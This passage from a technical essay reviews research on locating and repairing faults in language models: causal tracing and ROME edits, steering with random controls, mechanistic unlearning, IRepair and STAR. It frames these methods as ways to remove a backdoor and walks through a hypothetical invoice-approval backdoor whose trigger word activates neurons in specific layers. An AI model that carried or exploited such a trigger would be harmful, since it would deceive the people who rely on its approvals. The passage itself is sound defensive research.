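In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive assumption that the place to repair a model is where the problem is. They tested it on facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and six billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measures how much of the probability comes back:

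tracing effect = (p restored − p with noise) / (p original − p with noise)

If restoring the blocks around layer 6 raised the probability to 0.47, the effect at that layer would be about 0.51.

Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They also tried to replace each fact with a false one, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP block. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on tracing effects averaged over many facts. The researchers applied it separately at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

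The location found by tracing was a poor guide to editing. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME may have worked too well for this test to be informative. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much of it unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage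 points. Tracing helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy prompt they had used for tracing, a goal with little practical use.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers damages a model badly. They also suggest that tracing and editing involve different questions, since tracing finds the activations that carry a fact, while editing requires knowing which weights would change the answer if altered.

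These results cover short factual statements in models with up to six billion parameters. A backdoor might be easier to locate for repair, because training adds it to an otherwise normal model, but this experiment did not test that.

### Edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit can be misleading evidence for a location. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was highly significant.

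This is weaker evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness than it seems, because the steering vectors were crude, based on the average difference between activations on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch next used training to find the best change for each set of heads. With these optimized changes, random heads often did as well as the selected heads, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the full fine-tuning, and the classifier had not been particularly accurate on any of the five.

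A random control is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough. The selected heads may have beaten random ones at first because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the steering vectors. A better repair method removed the advantage. However, the researchers judged the edits mainly by whether answers were truthful and informative, so changing random heads might still do more harm to the model's other abilities.

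Researchers have seen something similar in unlearning, training a model to lose a fact or an ability. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of the model worked as well as changing the regions found by localization.

### A case where the location mattered

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion with a different way of locating facts and a harder test of whether an edit had worked. They trained three models with about seven to nine billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only certain components.

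Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into stages. Some MLP blocks look up the athlete and add information about the sport to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing and attribution patching favour the later components because these methods score a component by its effect on the output. To find the lookup blocks, they trained classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest.

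After the edits, the researchers asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format. Accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher for models with edited lookup blocks than for models edited by the other methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the removed information when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, but only about 20% when the edits were in the lookup blocks. After edits to components chosen by their effect on the output, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

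The experiment was well controlled. Most of the methods changed the same number of parameters, and the researchers also tried editing random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the entire model. But editing the lookup blocks did not always help. Most methods did about equally well when the task was to make the model associate every player of a given sport with golf.

Guo and colleagues confirm the earlier result on causal tracing, which often worked no better than training the whole model. They also find that another kind of location can be useful, especially if the repair has to survive rephrased questions and further training. Hase and colleagues also tested paraphrases, but not a change of format or retraining. For a backdoor, the equivalent of the lookup blocks would be the components that recognize the trigger, rather than those that produce the attacker's output. Guo and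 colleagues could find the lookup blocks because other researchers had already worked out how models recall facts. Someone investigating a new anomaly would have to work out its mechanism first.

No one can be sure which weights store a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, so it is hard to check whether a localization method has found them. *LACUNA* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers choose the parameters that will store the knowledge before they train the model on the data. It could show whether unlearning fails because methods target the wrong parameters or because targeting the right ones doesn't help. Using one attribution method to label the correct parameters and then testing other methods against those labels would measure only whether the methods agree.

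### Repairing the most sensitive block

Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, took their approach from program slicing, which narrows a program down to the statements that could affect a particular result. Their goal was to stop language models from producing toxic text. At every training step, IRepair takes a small batch of toxic texts, calculates how the model's loss on them would change with each weight, and scores each transformer block:

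sensitivity = √(sum of the squared gradients of the block's weights)

It then trains only the highest-scoring block, using non-toxic texts that begin with the same prompts. An optional penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

The table shows averages from tests on three GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both. DPO is a standard method that trains a model to prefer good examples to bad ones.

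| Method | What it changes | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Training on non-toxic text | all weights | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| The same, with the penalty | all weights | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO | all weights | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | most sensitive block at each step | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair, with the penalty | most sensitive block at each step | 4.9 | 19.0 |
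| Fixed version | block that was most sensitive at the start | 40.9 | 18.0 |
| Fixed version, with the penalty | block that was most sensitive at the start | 28.0 | 18.9 |
| Reversed version | least sensitive block at each step | 41.1 | 19.2 |
| Reversed version, with the penalty | least sensitive block at each step | 43.4 | 19.3 |

IRepair removed far more toxicity than the methods that changed every weight, and did less damage. This may be partly because it used a learning rate 20 to 50 times that of DPO. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method, and argue that a repair can take larger steps when it changes only a small part of the model.

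The fixed version is the most relevant to an investigator, who would normally locate the problem once and then repair it there. It hardly reduced toxicity in two of the three models. In the third, GPT-2 XL, it worked as well as the full method when the researchers included the penalty. One block in that model was 28% more sensitive than the next, while the gap in the other two models was no more than 8%. A single location was enough only when one block clearly stood out; otherwise, the repair had to move from block to block during training. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) studies the same choice in unlearning, namely which parameters to update and whether to change the selection later.

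The reversed version shows that the choice of block matters, but it is a weak baseline because blocks with small gradients have little influence on the loss. A fairer control would change a random block at each step. Like the original method, this would make small changes throughout the model, and it might get much of the same benefit. Without this control, we can't tell how much the sensitivity scores contributed. The scores are also computed only from toxic text, so a block with large gradients on every kind of text would rank first even if it had no special connection with toxicity.

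### Repairing individual neurons

*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes STAR, which works at a finer scale and repairs models that write code. When a model chooses the wrong token, STAR scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient. A high score means the neuron was active during the mistake and changing it would help. The researchers call these neurons "buggy". STAR then calculates how the model's final vector would have to move for the model to choose the right token, and adjusts the buggy neurons' output weights to move it that way.

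The researchers compared STAR with MINT, an earlier method that patches one neuron at a time, and with ordinary gradient descent on all the neurons. On a set of short Python tasks, CodeLlama-7B got 77% of tokens right before repair. MINT raised this to 83%, gradient descent to 91% and STAR to 95%. With OpenCoder-8B, however, STAR and gradient descent both reached 99.7%. The researchers measured these scores on the same examples they used for the repairs. STAR also calculates its changes differently from gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing particular neurons. None of the main comparisons includes randomly chosen neurons.

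The side effects are more informative. Gu and colleagues scored each repair from 0 to 1 (higher is better) on how well it carried over to other examples with the same correct answer, and on how little it disturbed examples with different answers. The layer variant of STAR changes hundreds of times as many neurons as the neuron variant.

| Method | CodeLlama: carries over / leaves others alone | StarCoder2 | OpenCoder |
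|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.90 / 0.53 |
| STAR | 0.93 / 0.11 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.89 |
| STAR, layer variant | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.05 / 0.97 |
| STAR, neuron variant | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
| MINT | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

The most narrowly targeted repairs did almost no harm, but they fixed almost nothing beyond the example they were made for. That would be a serious problem with a backdoor, because the repair has to work on triggered inputs that nobody has flagged yet. Even a targeted repair can have side effects nearby. After a repair with STAR made one model write "job" at the end of a command, the model also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it had previously written "nodes" correctly.

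STAR's results support ranking layers before neurons. When Gu and colleagues ranked all neurons together, performance dropped sharply once they changed fewer than about a sixteenth of them. Performance stayed high when they selected layers first and ranked neurons only within those layers. They point out that gradients have different scales at different depths, which makes comparing neurons' scores across layers unfair.

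Rashedi and Schupp (2024), in *Repairing neural networks for image classification problems using spectrum-based fault localization*, used suspiciousness scores directly to repair image classifiers. Their method counts hits for each neuron, then lowers the activations of the most suspicious neurons and raises those of less suspicious ones, without lengthy retraining. Mean accuracy rose by 0.68 and 0.46 percentage points in two settings, and one model's accuracy rose by 15.73 points. But changing many activations at once might improve a poorly balanced network regardless of which neurons are chosen. Applying the same adjustment to randomly selected neurons would test whether the suspiciousness scores had identified the right ones.

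### Why the best repair may be somewhere else

In the Tetris experiment, the defect was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square can be turned. Several students, all working without the ranked list, left the setting alone and changed the code that calculates rotations, which stopped the squares from rising. Parnin and Orso suggest that a localization tool may help programmers correct the defect instead of hiding the failure. Completion times don't measure this benefit, but the evidence for it comes from only a few students.

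Sometimes, though, it is better to make the repair somewhere other than at the defect. Suppose a function returns temperatures in Fahrenheit but is documented as returning Celsius. Of the twenty parts of the program that use the function, nineteen convert the result to Celsius. Correcting the function would break those nineteen, so it is safer to add the missing conversion to the twentieth.

The components of a neural network adapt to one another in a similar way during training, and Humbatova and colleagues found many different fixes for most of the faulty training programs they studied. In the invoice example from the first section, there are at least three places to consider:

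- Disabling the block in layer 20 would stop the backdoor and might also stop the model from approving honest invoices.
- Changing the neurons in layer 3, which recognize the odd word, would remove the backdoor at its source. But if the attacker had also trained the model to respond to misspellings of the word, and other neurons recognized those, the repair would miss them.
- The head in layer 6 might collect the signal from all those neurons. Changing it would block every version of the trigger at once, but would leave the neurons in layer 3 intact, and later training might reconnect them.

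Weight Patching could help identify the source if the investigator had a clean earlier version of the model. The best place to repair would still depend on whether the priority was to preserve normal approvals, block unknown versions of the trigger, or keep the backdoor from returning.

Repairs are easy to undo on a copy of the model, so the investigator can use the ranking as a shortlist and try repairing several places. For comparison, it would make sense to also repair a random component and, separately, the whole model. The investigator should then test each repaired copy on new inputs with variations of the trigger and on a large set of ordinary invoices, and put it through a round of further training.
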